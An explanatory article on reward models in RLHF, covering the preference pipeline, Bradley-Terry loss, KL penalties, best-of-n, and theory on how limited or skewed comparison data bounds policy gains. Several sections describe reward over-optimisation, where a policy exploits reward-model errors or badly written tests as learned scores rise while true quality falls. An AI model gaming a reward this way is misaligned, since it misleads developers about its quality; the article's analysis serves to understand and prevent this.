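# Reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the risks of training them on small or unknown data

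## What a reward model is and what it does in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one in each pair. Developers then train a second neural network, the reward model, on those choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which should be higher for the kind of answer people preferred. In the last phase of training, the reward model scores what the language model writes, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

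The people who made the comparisons take no part in that last phase. For any response unlike the ones they compared, the reward model extrapolates its score from their choices. How reliable that score is depends on how many comparisons they made, how careful they were, and what kinds of responses they compared.

### Why people cannot score every output

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The system being trained, called the policy, produces an output, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that earn higher rewards. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Nobody has a formula for scoring the quality of a summary or the tact of a reply, so those rewards have to come from human judgement, and training requires a great many of them.

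*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used a reward model because its systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could pay people to watch. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot. The contractors picked the better clip, typically in three to five seconds, and a network fitted to their choices supplied the reward during training. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions, and the experiments with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which the team saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. Earlier researchers had also learned rewards from preferences,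 though in much simpler settings.

Training a language model also takes many scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model that follows instructions. Its reinforcement learning phase ran for 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one response that needed a score. The episodes ran in 500 batches of 512. The model was updated after each batch and then wrote the responses for the next one, so nobody could have scored them in advance.

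If a person needs one minute per response, a run takes about 4,300 hours of labour. The project's 40 or so contractors could have done that in a little over 100 hours each, but OpenAI would have had to pay for it again with every change of setting or model size. With a reward model, people do the work once, before the policy is trained. Ouyang and colleagues used a single reward model for policies of three sizes. Runs can also be much longer than theirs. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert mentions thousands or millions of batches.

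### The pipeline

The procedure for language models took its usual form in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts. InstructGPT extended it to a wide range of instructions. Both projects began with a base model, a language model already trained to predict text from a large corpus, and first fine-tuned it on good answers written by people. The remaining steps form a cycle of sampling answers, comparing them, training the reward model and optimising the policy.

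The first step is to sample responses for annotators to compare. Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from the current policy, the model it was trained from, several baselines, and the Reddit users' own summaries. The choice of sources determines the data's coverage, meaning the kinds of response that the comparisons include. For example, if the samples include no rambling answers, the comparisons will contain no evidence that people dislike rambling.

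Annotators then compare responses to the same prompt. Lambert gives a typical case in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, where the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the color to how light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first. The prompt, the two responses and the choice make up one preference pair, which is all the reward model receives from the comparison. The pair does not record why the annotator chose that response, so the training signal would be the same whether the reason was the physics, the confident tone or the absence of slang.

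Christiano and colleagues found that asking people for comparisons rather than scores out of ten made the task easier for them, at least in some domains, and was just as useful for learning what they preferred.

Annotators can also rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. This builds a large data set quickly, but pairs from the same prompt are far from independent evidence. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, each response could appear in as many as eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. Treating all the pairs from a prompt as one training example fixed the overfitting. A count of preference pairs can therefore overstate the size of a data set, and the number of distinct prompts is probably a better measure.

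Developers train the reward model on the preference pairs, then optimise the policy against it. They can then sample from the improved policy, collect new comparisons and repeat the process. Preference pairs are called on-policy data when their responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT came from models fine-tuned on demonstrations, and only some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. By the later rounds, the reward model was therefore scoring text from a policy that had drifted from the models that generated most of its training pairs.

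### The network and its loss function

A language model turns text into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Its last layer, the unembedding layer, converts a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a linear layer that has one output. In the usual design, as Lambert describes it, they read the new layer's output at the final token, after the network has processed the whole response.

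If the network's vectors have 4,096 entries, the new layer has only 4,097 weights, including the constant term, while the rest of the network has billions. Stiennon and colleagues set the new layer's weights at random and copied the others from their fine-tuned summariser. Reusing these trained weights makes the method workable with tens of thousands of comparisons, because the network can already process English and the preference pairs only have to shape the mapping from text to score.

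Training needs a rule that connects scores with choices, and almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives responses $A$ and $B$ the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation rather than a law of nature, which seems right because the model assumes that one number per response can account for people's choices.

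A reward model's prediction of which response people will prefer depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their annotators' demonstrations.

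The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

If the reward model scores $A$ 1 point higher than $B$, it predicts that a person will prefer $A$ with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73%. The loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, if the annotator chose $A$, and $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31, if the annotator chose $B$.

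| Gap $r_A - r_B$ | Predicted preference for $A$ | Loss if the annotator chose $A$ | Loss if the annotator chose $B$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The top row is the baseline for judging any reported result. A reward model with no information about preferences gives every response the same score, so its loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.693, on every pair. Held-out accuracy is the share of preference pairs kept out of training on which the model's choice matches the recorded one. For this model it is 50%, because it can only guess.

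Two reward models can have the same accuracy but different losses. Suppose that 73 people in 100 prefer $A$. A reward model with a gap of 1 predicts this proportion correctly, and its average loss over the 100 people is 0.58. That is the lowest loss possible on this pair, though it is not far below the 0.693 a model would get by scoring both responses equally. A reward model with a gap of 3 ranks the responses the same way, so its accuracy is the same, but its average loss is 0.86, which is worse than having no information. Accuracy doesn't measure this overconfidence, but it affects the policy's training, which uses the size of the score as well as the order.

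When the reward model already favors the better answer, a wrong label also pushes on the scores harder than a right one. The strength of the push is one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice. If the two scores differ by 3, a label that agrees with the reward model pushes with strength 0.05 and one that disagrees pushes with strength 0.95, about twenty times as hard. The stronger push is useful if the reward model is mistaken, but it makes the scores worse if the annotator clicked on the wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such slips by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which keeps the loss on any one pair below about 3. The loss functions published by Stiennon and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues do not include this assumption.

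The basic loss also ignores how strongly someone preferred the winning response. Meta's Llama 2 project added a margin that required a larger score gap when the preference was stronger, but Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing gains. Developers usually go through the preference data only once, because further passes lead to overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues found their reward model quite sensitive to the number of passes, though it tolerated changes of up to 50% in the learning rate.

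### Optimising the policy

Once the reward model is ready, developers freeze it and train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the response that the policy $\pi$ generates, and $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this phase. A larger $\beta$ penalizes that movement more.

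In each round, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the frozen copy computes how probable the same text was at the start of training. The optimisation algorithm then makes responses that did better than expected more likely and the others less likely. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can shift in one update. PPO needs a further network, the value function, to estimate the expected reward, and both teams started that network from a copy of the reward model. Some newer algorithms don't use a value function.

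For a single response, the penalty is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the frozen copy. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02. If a response has 100 tokens, each about 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under the frozen copy, the logarithm of the ratio is 100 and the penalty is 2. The response then has to score 2 points more than the frozen copy's responses to offset the penalty. By the Bradley–Terry formula, about 88% of people should prefer a response with a 2-point lead.

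Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers varied, when training might otherwise reduce them to a single kind. It also keeps the policy from writing text too different from the text the reward model was trained on. The second reason depends on the assumption that a reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to its training pairs.

The penalty discourages the policy from leaving that neighbourhood but does not prevent it. If the reward model overrates some odd style by 5 points, the policy can drift a long way in that direction and still gain more reward than it loses to the penalty. Raising $\beta$ penalises drift more heavily, but it does the same to real improvements, since the formula does not separate the two. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the score keeps rising while true quality falls, and Stiennon and colleagues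 had already observed it in 2020.

Training with a reward model worked well enough to spread. Stiennon and colleagues used it to train a summarization model with 1.3 billion parameters, and human judges preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from examples. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They had fitted InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and did not claim to have captured human values in general.

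### Best-of-n

A reward model can also improve answers without reinforcement learning. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model generates $n$ responses to the same prompt, and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. This method doesn't change the language model's weights, but it requires generating $n$ times as much text for each answer.

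Researchers like best-of-n for experiments because it needs no training run and lets them control how strongly they optimize against the reward model by changing $n$. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts overlapping words between a summary and a reference. As $n$ increased, summary quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by their reward models.

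Rejection sampling also starts by scoring many responses, but the developer then fine-tunes the language model on the highest-scoring ones. Lambert notes that Meta used this method for Llama 2 Chat and Anthropic used it for an early assistant. The reward model here filters the training data, so any systematic error in its scores carries over into the data it selects.

### Where reward models are used now

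In 2022 a learned reward model was the obvious source of reward for a language model, but developers now have an alternative for some tasks. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, or a programming task comes with tests, they can check the result automatically and reward the policy for being correct. Such a check uses no preference data, so a shortage of comparisons cannot harm it, although a policy can still exploit a badly written test. Automatic checks don't work for tasks such as writing a letter of condolence, because no program can verify that the tone is right.

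For open-ended work like that, developers can prompt an existing language model to act as a judge and pick the better of two responses. They can also write a rubric, a list of criteria for the task, and have a language model grade each response against it, or they can train a reward model on preference pairs. According to Lambert, judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on benchmarks for judging responses, but they are cheaper to set up, and developers use them widely in both evaluation and training. Lambert adds that performance on those benchmarks does not correlate well with usefulness in practice, so the lead of trained reward models may matter less than it appears to. Developers don't need preference pairs to use a judge, but its judgments still depend on the data it was trained on, which they may know nothing about.

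Learned reward models are still used mainly where quality is a matter of taste or judgement and training needs many scores. They score a response in one pass through the network, whereas a judge that explains its verdict has to write out the explanation. Researchers are still building and testing reward models, and Lambert lists benchmarks for them in general chat, multiple languages, document retrieval, agents and images. Other learned reward models grew out of correctness checks and do not need preference pairs. An outcome reward model trains on labels that mark whole solutions as right or wrong, and a process reward model trains on labels for individual steps.

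Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so pairs that are few, noisy or narrow are a problem for it too.

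## What the theory says a limited set of comparisons can determine

More comparisons correct only some of a reward model's errors. Annotators' random mistakes average out as comparisons accumulate, but when two different sets of scores predict exactly the same choices, no number of further comparisons of the same kind can distinguish them. Theorists have worked out where this happens and how much a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. Their results depend on strong simplifying assumptions, such as that rewards follow a bell curve or that only the last layer of a network learns.

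### What stays open with unlimited data

Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices don't show how a response to one prompt compares with a response to another. A developer could therefore add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any of the model's predictions about these comparisons. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats such an ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the developer's intended use.

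By this test the per-prompt constant is harmless when the scores serve to optimise a policy. The usual objective, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, has a known solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies all of these factors by the same amount, which the rescaling cancels, so the policy doesn't change. Best-of-n doesn't change either, because it only chooses among responses to one prompt. The constant matters if the developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps everything that scores above 2 as training data. That filter would favour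 some prompts over others for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share of people who choose each of two responses determines the gap between their scores. If annotators never disagreed or made mistakes, their choices would reveal only the order of the scores. For example, scores of 0, 1 and 2 put three responses in the same order as scores of 0, 1.9 and 2, so best-of-n picks the same winner under both. But with $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that assigns equal probability to all three, the optimal policy produces the middle response 24% of the time under the first set of scores and 44% under the second. Some disagreement among annotators is therefore useful, provided it reflects how close the responses are in quality.

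### Whose preference the reward model learns

People also often disagree because they want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback, including on whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

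Suppose that 80% of the customers have high incomes. Reading about the grant lowers each high-income customer's benefit by 1 unit and raises each low-income customer's by 20, so including it raises the average benefit by 3.2 units per customer. But 80% of the choices go against it, and the fitted reward model scores it $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ points below the other content. The gap would be the same if the information were worth 2 units to a low-income customer, or 2,000, because a comparison records which option someone chose but not how much the choice affected them.

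With more than two responses, the fitted reward can rank one response above another that most annotators prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the fitted reward ranks responses by an old voting rule called Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C, but B beats C every time, which lifts B's average above A's. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 points ahead of A, and so predict that 58% of people prefer B to A, when 60% actually prefer A. If C had not been among the samples, A would have come first, so the choice of which responses to compare can reverse the order of two others.

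The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that these problems don't arise if disagreement behaves like random noise with the same distribution for every response. The reward model then ranks responses by their average benefit. The Pell Grant example violates that condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about ordinary content. They also prove that, in general, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Average benefit is itself a debatable target because it gives great weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which they note could be dangerous.

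Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to annotators. HH-RLHF, a data set published by Anthropic, contains pairs of chatbot answers. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the pairs and the more harmless one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They tested all three on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above a safe one.

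| Training pairs | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both halves judges ordinary helpfulness almost as well as the specialised model, but it still favours the harmful answer on a quarter of the jailbreaks. A developer who received the combined pairs without a record of the two instructions would have no obvious way to explain this unintended compromise.

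The paper's remedy is a reward model that returns a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. The responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness pairs and 77% for the harmlessness pairs, but only 53% for the mixture. A low share is a warning sign that a developer can compute without knowing how the annotators worked. Ranking responses by a pessimistic score, the 1st percentile of the range, cut one version's failure rate on jailbreaks from 32.1% to 13.4% and left its helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. The range reflects conflict among the labels but not a shortage of them, which needs a different treatment.

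### Coverage

Adding a constant to the rewards is harmless only if it is added to all the responses to a prompt. Suppose that annotators compare two short answers with each other and two long answers with each other, but never a short one with a long one. Their choices determine the reward gap within each pair, but not the gap between short and long answers. A developer could add 10 points to both long answers without changing any prediction about the recorded pairs, and the policy would then write long answers. A neural network still produces some gap between short and long answers, which it extrapolates from other prompts and from its starting weights.

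If each response has its own separate reward, the comparisons must at least link all the responses into one connected network. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, go further and ask how the quality of the coverage affects the policy. In their model a fixed function describes each response by $d$ numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Only the weights $\theta$ come from the comparisons. This corresponds to a reward model in which developers train the last layer and freeze the rest. With $n$ comparisons, the best-fitting weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

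$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_{\Sigma} \le C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\theta^\star$ are the true weights and $C$ does not depend on $n$. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

The subscript $\Sigma$ means that an error in a given direction is scaled by how much the compared responses differed in that direction. The bound therefore limits the error in the weight on length only if some pairs differed in length. If none did, that error could be any size and the bound would still hold.

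Zhu and colleagues show the consequence using four responses and two features that matter. The features are abstract in the proof, which is easier to follow if one means that the response invents a source and the other means that it includes an example.

| Response | Invents a source | Includes an example | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1.0 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 |
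| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 |

Annotators compare responses 1 and 2 in all but one of the $n$ comparisons, and responses 2 and 3 once. In that single comparison, the Bradley–Terry model gives the annotator a 27% chance of choosing response 2, the worse one. If the annotator does choose it, the best-fitting reward adds points for inventing a source, and a policy that maximises this reward picks response 1 or 2, whose true reward is at least one point below that of response 4. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. For large $n$ it is about 0.27, the chance of the wrong label multiplied by the one-point loss.

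A held-out test would not reveal the mistake. Of a million comparisons, 999,999 are between responses 1 and 2, and the reward model predicts those as well as possible. As $n$ grows, its average error on the kind of pairs it trained on shrinks towards zero, but the policy's expected loss stays the same. Low error on the training distribution therefore does not guarantee a good policy.

The remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting an amount from each score to reflect its uncertainty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest case, in which one response has a slightly higher estimated reward than another but is much less certain. If the estimates are 1.1 ± 2 and 1.0 ± 0.1, maximising the estimated reward selects the first response, while pessimism selects the second.

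Zhu and colleagues' version scores each policy by its lowest reward across all the weights compatible with the comparisons. With response 3 as the zero point, the worst-case reward of response 4 climbs towards 0.1 as $n$ grows, because the two responses differ only in that response 4 includes an example, a feature that nearly all the comparisons tested. Responses 1 and 2 both involve an invented source, which only one comparison tested, and their worst-case reward stays low however large $n$ gets. The pessimistic policy picks response 4, and the bound on its loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Response 4 was never part of a comparison, but the evidence about examples applies to it because the reward is a weighted sum.

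Pessimism succeeds here because the data cover the features of the best response well. If the best response had a feature that the comparisons barely tested, a pessimistic policy would not choose it. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any method, the worst-case loss over all problems with a given quality of coverage is at least of the order of $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\Lambda$ grows as the data cover the best policy less well. If $\Lambda$ doubles, a developer needs four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The same mathematics suggests next collecting comparisons between responses that differ in ways the existing data have hardly tested.

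These proofs don't fully extend to a real reward model, in which all the layers learn. For that case, Zhu and colleagues give only a bound with a term that doesn't vanish as $n$ grows. They also offer their analysis as a rationale for the KL penalty. That rationale holds to the extent that the compared responses resemble what the starting model writes, because the penalty measures distance from that model and doesn't depend on the comparisons.

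Barla and colleagues point out that developers often train on preference data from other systems. The responses in UltraFeedback, for example, come from a pool of language models that includes GPT-4, whose output probabilities outsiders cannot see. Their method trains several policies on separate parts of the preference data and favours responses on which the policies agree. It can be used without information about where the responses came from. Its guarantee requires the data to cover one good policy, whereas ordinary DPO needs coverage of all the policies it might choose. The proof applies only to finite lists of prompts and responses, but the method also beat DPO in tests on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Splitting the data is presumably a serious drawback when there are only a few thousand pairs.

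### A reward that fits well and selects the worst response

Poor coverage causes harm through optimisation. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, illustrates this with one prompt and three possible responses. The starting model produces them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that annotators' choices happened to favour but that has no value in use. The rare third response has far more of this feature than the others, so the learned rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

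This reward looks excellent on the starting model's own output, where its correlation with true quality is 0.88. If annotators always chose the better of two different responses, its held-out accuracy would be about 92%, because nearly all such pairs compare the first response with the second. In 100 pairs drawn from the starting model, about four would include the third response.

The formula for the optimal policy shows what happens as the developer lowers $\beta$ and so optimises harder.

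| $\beta$ | Probability of third response | Average learned reward | Average true quality | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

At first the policy moves probability from the second response to the first, and true quality rises from 0.743 to 0.861. Once the second response has almost no probability left, the policy can raise the learned reward further only by moving probability from the first response to the third. That shift raises the learned reward by 0.02 points and lowers true quality by 0.5 points. Because the learned reward rises with each row of the table, a developer who watched only that number would think the policy was steadily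 improving.

Best-of-n has the same weakness. A batch of 100 samples includes the third response 87% of the time, and the reward model picks it whenever it appears.

Gans chose these numbers to show that the reversal is possible. They are not evidence of how often real reward models overrate a rare response, although a language model can write so many different things that such an error is plausible. The example shows that correlation and accuracy on ordinary output cannot rule the problem out. It also shows why the right amount of optimisation depends on the reward model. Here, a $\beta$ of 0.03 is close to ideal, and a sixth of that is worse than not optimising at all.

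### How much a given number of comparisons can buy

A developer cannot draw up such a table in practice, because true quality is unknown, but usually does know the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias ask how far it is worth optimising with a given number of comparisons, and how much improvement to expect.

Their model has a large collection of possible responses. Each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random selection of the responses admissible, and each response has probability $p$ of being in it. The preference data consist of $M$ comparisons, on pairs picked without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. A base policy that knows nothing about the rewards earns $\mu$ on average. The trained policy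 may use the comparisons in any way at all, as long as its average KL divergence from the base policy is at most $K$. Its gain $\Delta$ is its average reward minus $\mu$, and

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

with natural logarithms. Two separate limits apply, one from the KL budget and one from the data, and the smaller of them decides.

The proof for the KL budget starts from a standard inequality in information theory. If a policy has moved by a KL divergence of $K$ from the base policy, then for any quantity $f$ the average of $f$ under the new policy is at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the base policy. Take $f = t(R - \mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number. Since the base policy chooses without knowing the rewards, $R$ is normal under it, and the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. This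 gives $t\Delta \le K + t^2\sigma^2/2$, or

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The inequality holds for every $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The limit from the data follows from the number of responses compared, which is at most $2M$ for $M$ comparisons. The data give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. About $2pM$ of the compared responses are admissible for a given prompt. Even with their exact rewards, a policy could do no better than choose the best of them, or an uncompared response if all were below average. Let $Z$ be the gain from this choice. Then $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ over the admissible compared responses, and the average of that total is at most $(1 + 2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Taking logarithms gives the same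 inequality as before with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, and the same choice of $t$ finishes the proof.

This argument holds however the developer fits the reward model, so a better training method cannot raise the upper limit. The table gives that limit when the KL budget is large enough not to affect it.

| Comparisons $M$ | Ceiling with $p = 1$ | Ceiling with $p = 0.01$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3.9σ | 2.5σ |
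| 10,000 | 4.5σ | 3.3σ |
| 100,000 | 4.9σ | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4σ | 4.5σ |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the ceiling by about one standard deviation when every comparison is relevant to every prompt, and by about one and a half when only one in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt. The ceiling depends only on the product $pM$, the number of relevant comparisons. With $p = 0.01$, 100,000 comparisons give no higher a ceiling than 1,000 that are all relevant. A large dataset collected mostly on the wrong prompts therefore has much the same limit as a small one.

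Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to the upper bound. Annotators compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which uses up the $M$ comparisons and gives a full ranking. The policy then draws about $e^K$ of the admissible ranked responses at random and returns the best. For large budgets, its gain approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. The square root inside the logarithm halves the contribution of $M$, so the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about 1.4. Noisy labels lower the guarantee for small data sets but don't change how it grows, because a response's share of wins still approximates its rank.

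In practice, the KL budget should grow like $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. With 1,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the two limits meet at a budget of about 3.0, roughly the KL divergence of best-of-56. With $p = 1$, they meet at 7.6, which corresponds to best-of-n with $n$ above 5,000. Ten times as much data justifies raising the budget by only about 2.3.

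The theorem doesn't predict that quality will fall if the developer overshoots. With an ideal reward model, one that returns the average true reward given the comparisons, a bigger budget would bring no further gain but do no harm. The fall comes from errors like the one in Gans's example, which the theorem doesn't quantify. A developer also can't look up $p$, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise from one prompt to another. Their model also assumes that the reward of one response gives no information about the reward of another, whereas in Zhu and colleagues' model a single feature can connect thousands of responses. A real network presumably lies between the two and could exceed the ceiling implied by a literal count of its comparisons.

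Aouad and colleagues tested experimentally whether the formula describes real reward models. They used a published reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward model, which replaces human judges and supplies both the labels and the measure of true quality. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, sampled 600 responses to each from a small language model, and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward each reward model reached at any $n$.

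The peak gain grew almost linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. Across model sizes, clean and noisy labels, and two optimisation methods, this relationship explained between 95% and 99% of the variation ($R^2$ of 0.947 to 0.992). Growth proportional to $M$ explained at most 57%, and growth proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ about 80%. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. The theory also predicts growth with $\sqrt{K}$, which agrees with the early part of curves that Gao and colleagues measured in 2023.

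This is good evidence that returns to more preference data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. With the 0.6-billion-parameter models, $\log M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and the two curves have almost the same shape over this range of $M$. The fits also had a free starting level and slope, so they tested how the gain grows but not the height of the ceiling.

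Aouad and colleagues always used 300 pairs per prompt and enlarged $M$ by adding prompts, from two at the smallest size to 1,000 at the largest. The curve therefore shows the effect of adding prompts, and collecting more pairs on the same prompts might produce a different curve. No humans labelled the data, so the disagreements that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe could not arise. The experiments also did not train a policy with reinforcement learning. Both optimisation methods selected or reweighted responses that the starting model had already written, while a policy in training can learn to write responses that the starting model would almost never produce.

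## Studies of the human judgements behind the data

In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, a published reward model supplied the labels. Real preference data usually comes from people, most of them paid contractors. A few developers have published enough about these annotators to indicate how often they agree, why they disagree, and which irrelevant features of a response sway them.

### How developers collect comparisons

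Most developers buy comparisons from vendors, which recruit and manage annotators. In *Preference Data*, another chapter of the RLHF textbook, Lambert describes a typical smaller contract, which costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. The first batches are for calibration, and developers discard more of them than of the later ones. By the fourth or fifth week the data should visibly improve the model, though it sometimes doesn't. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data they never used in a final model.

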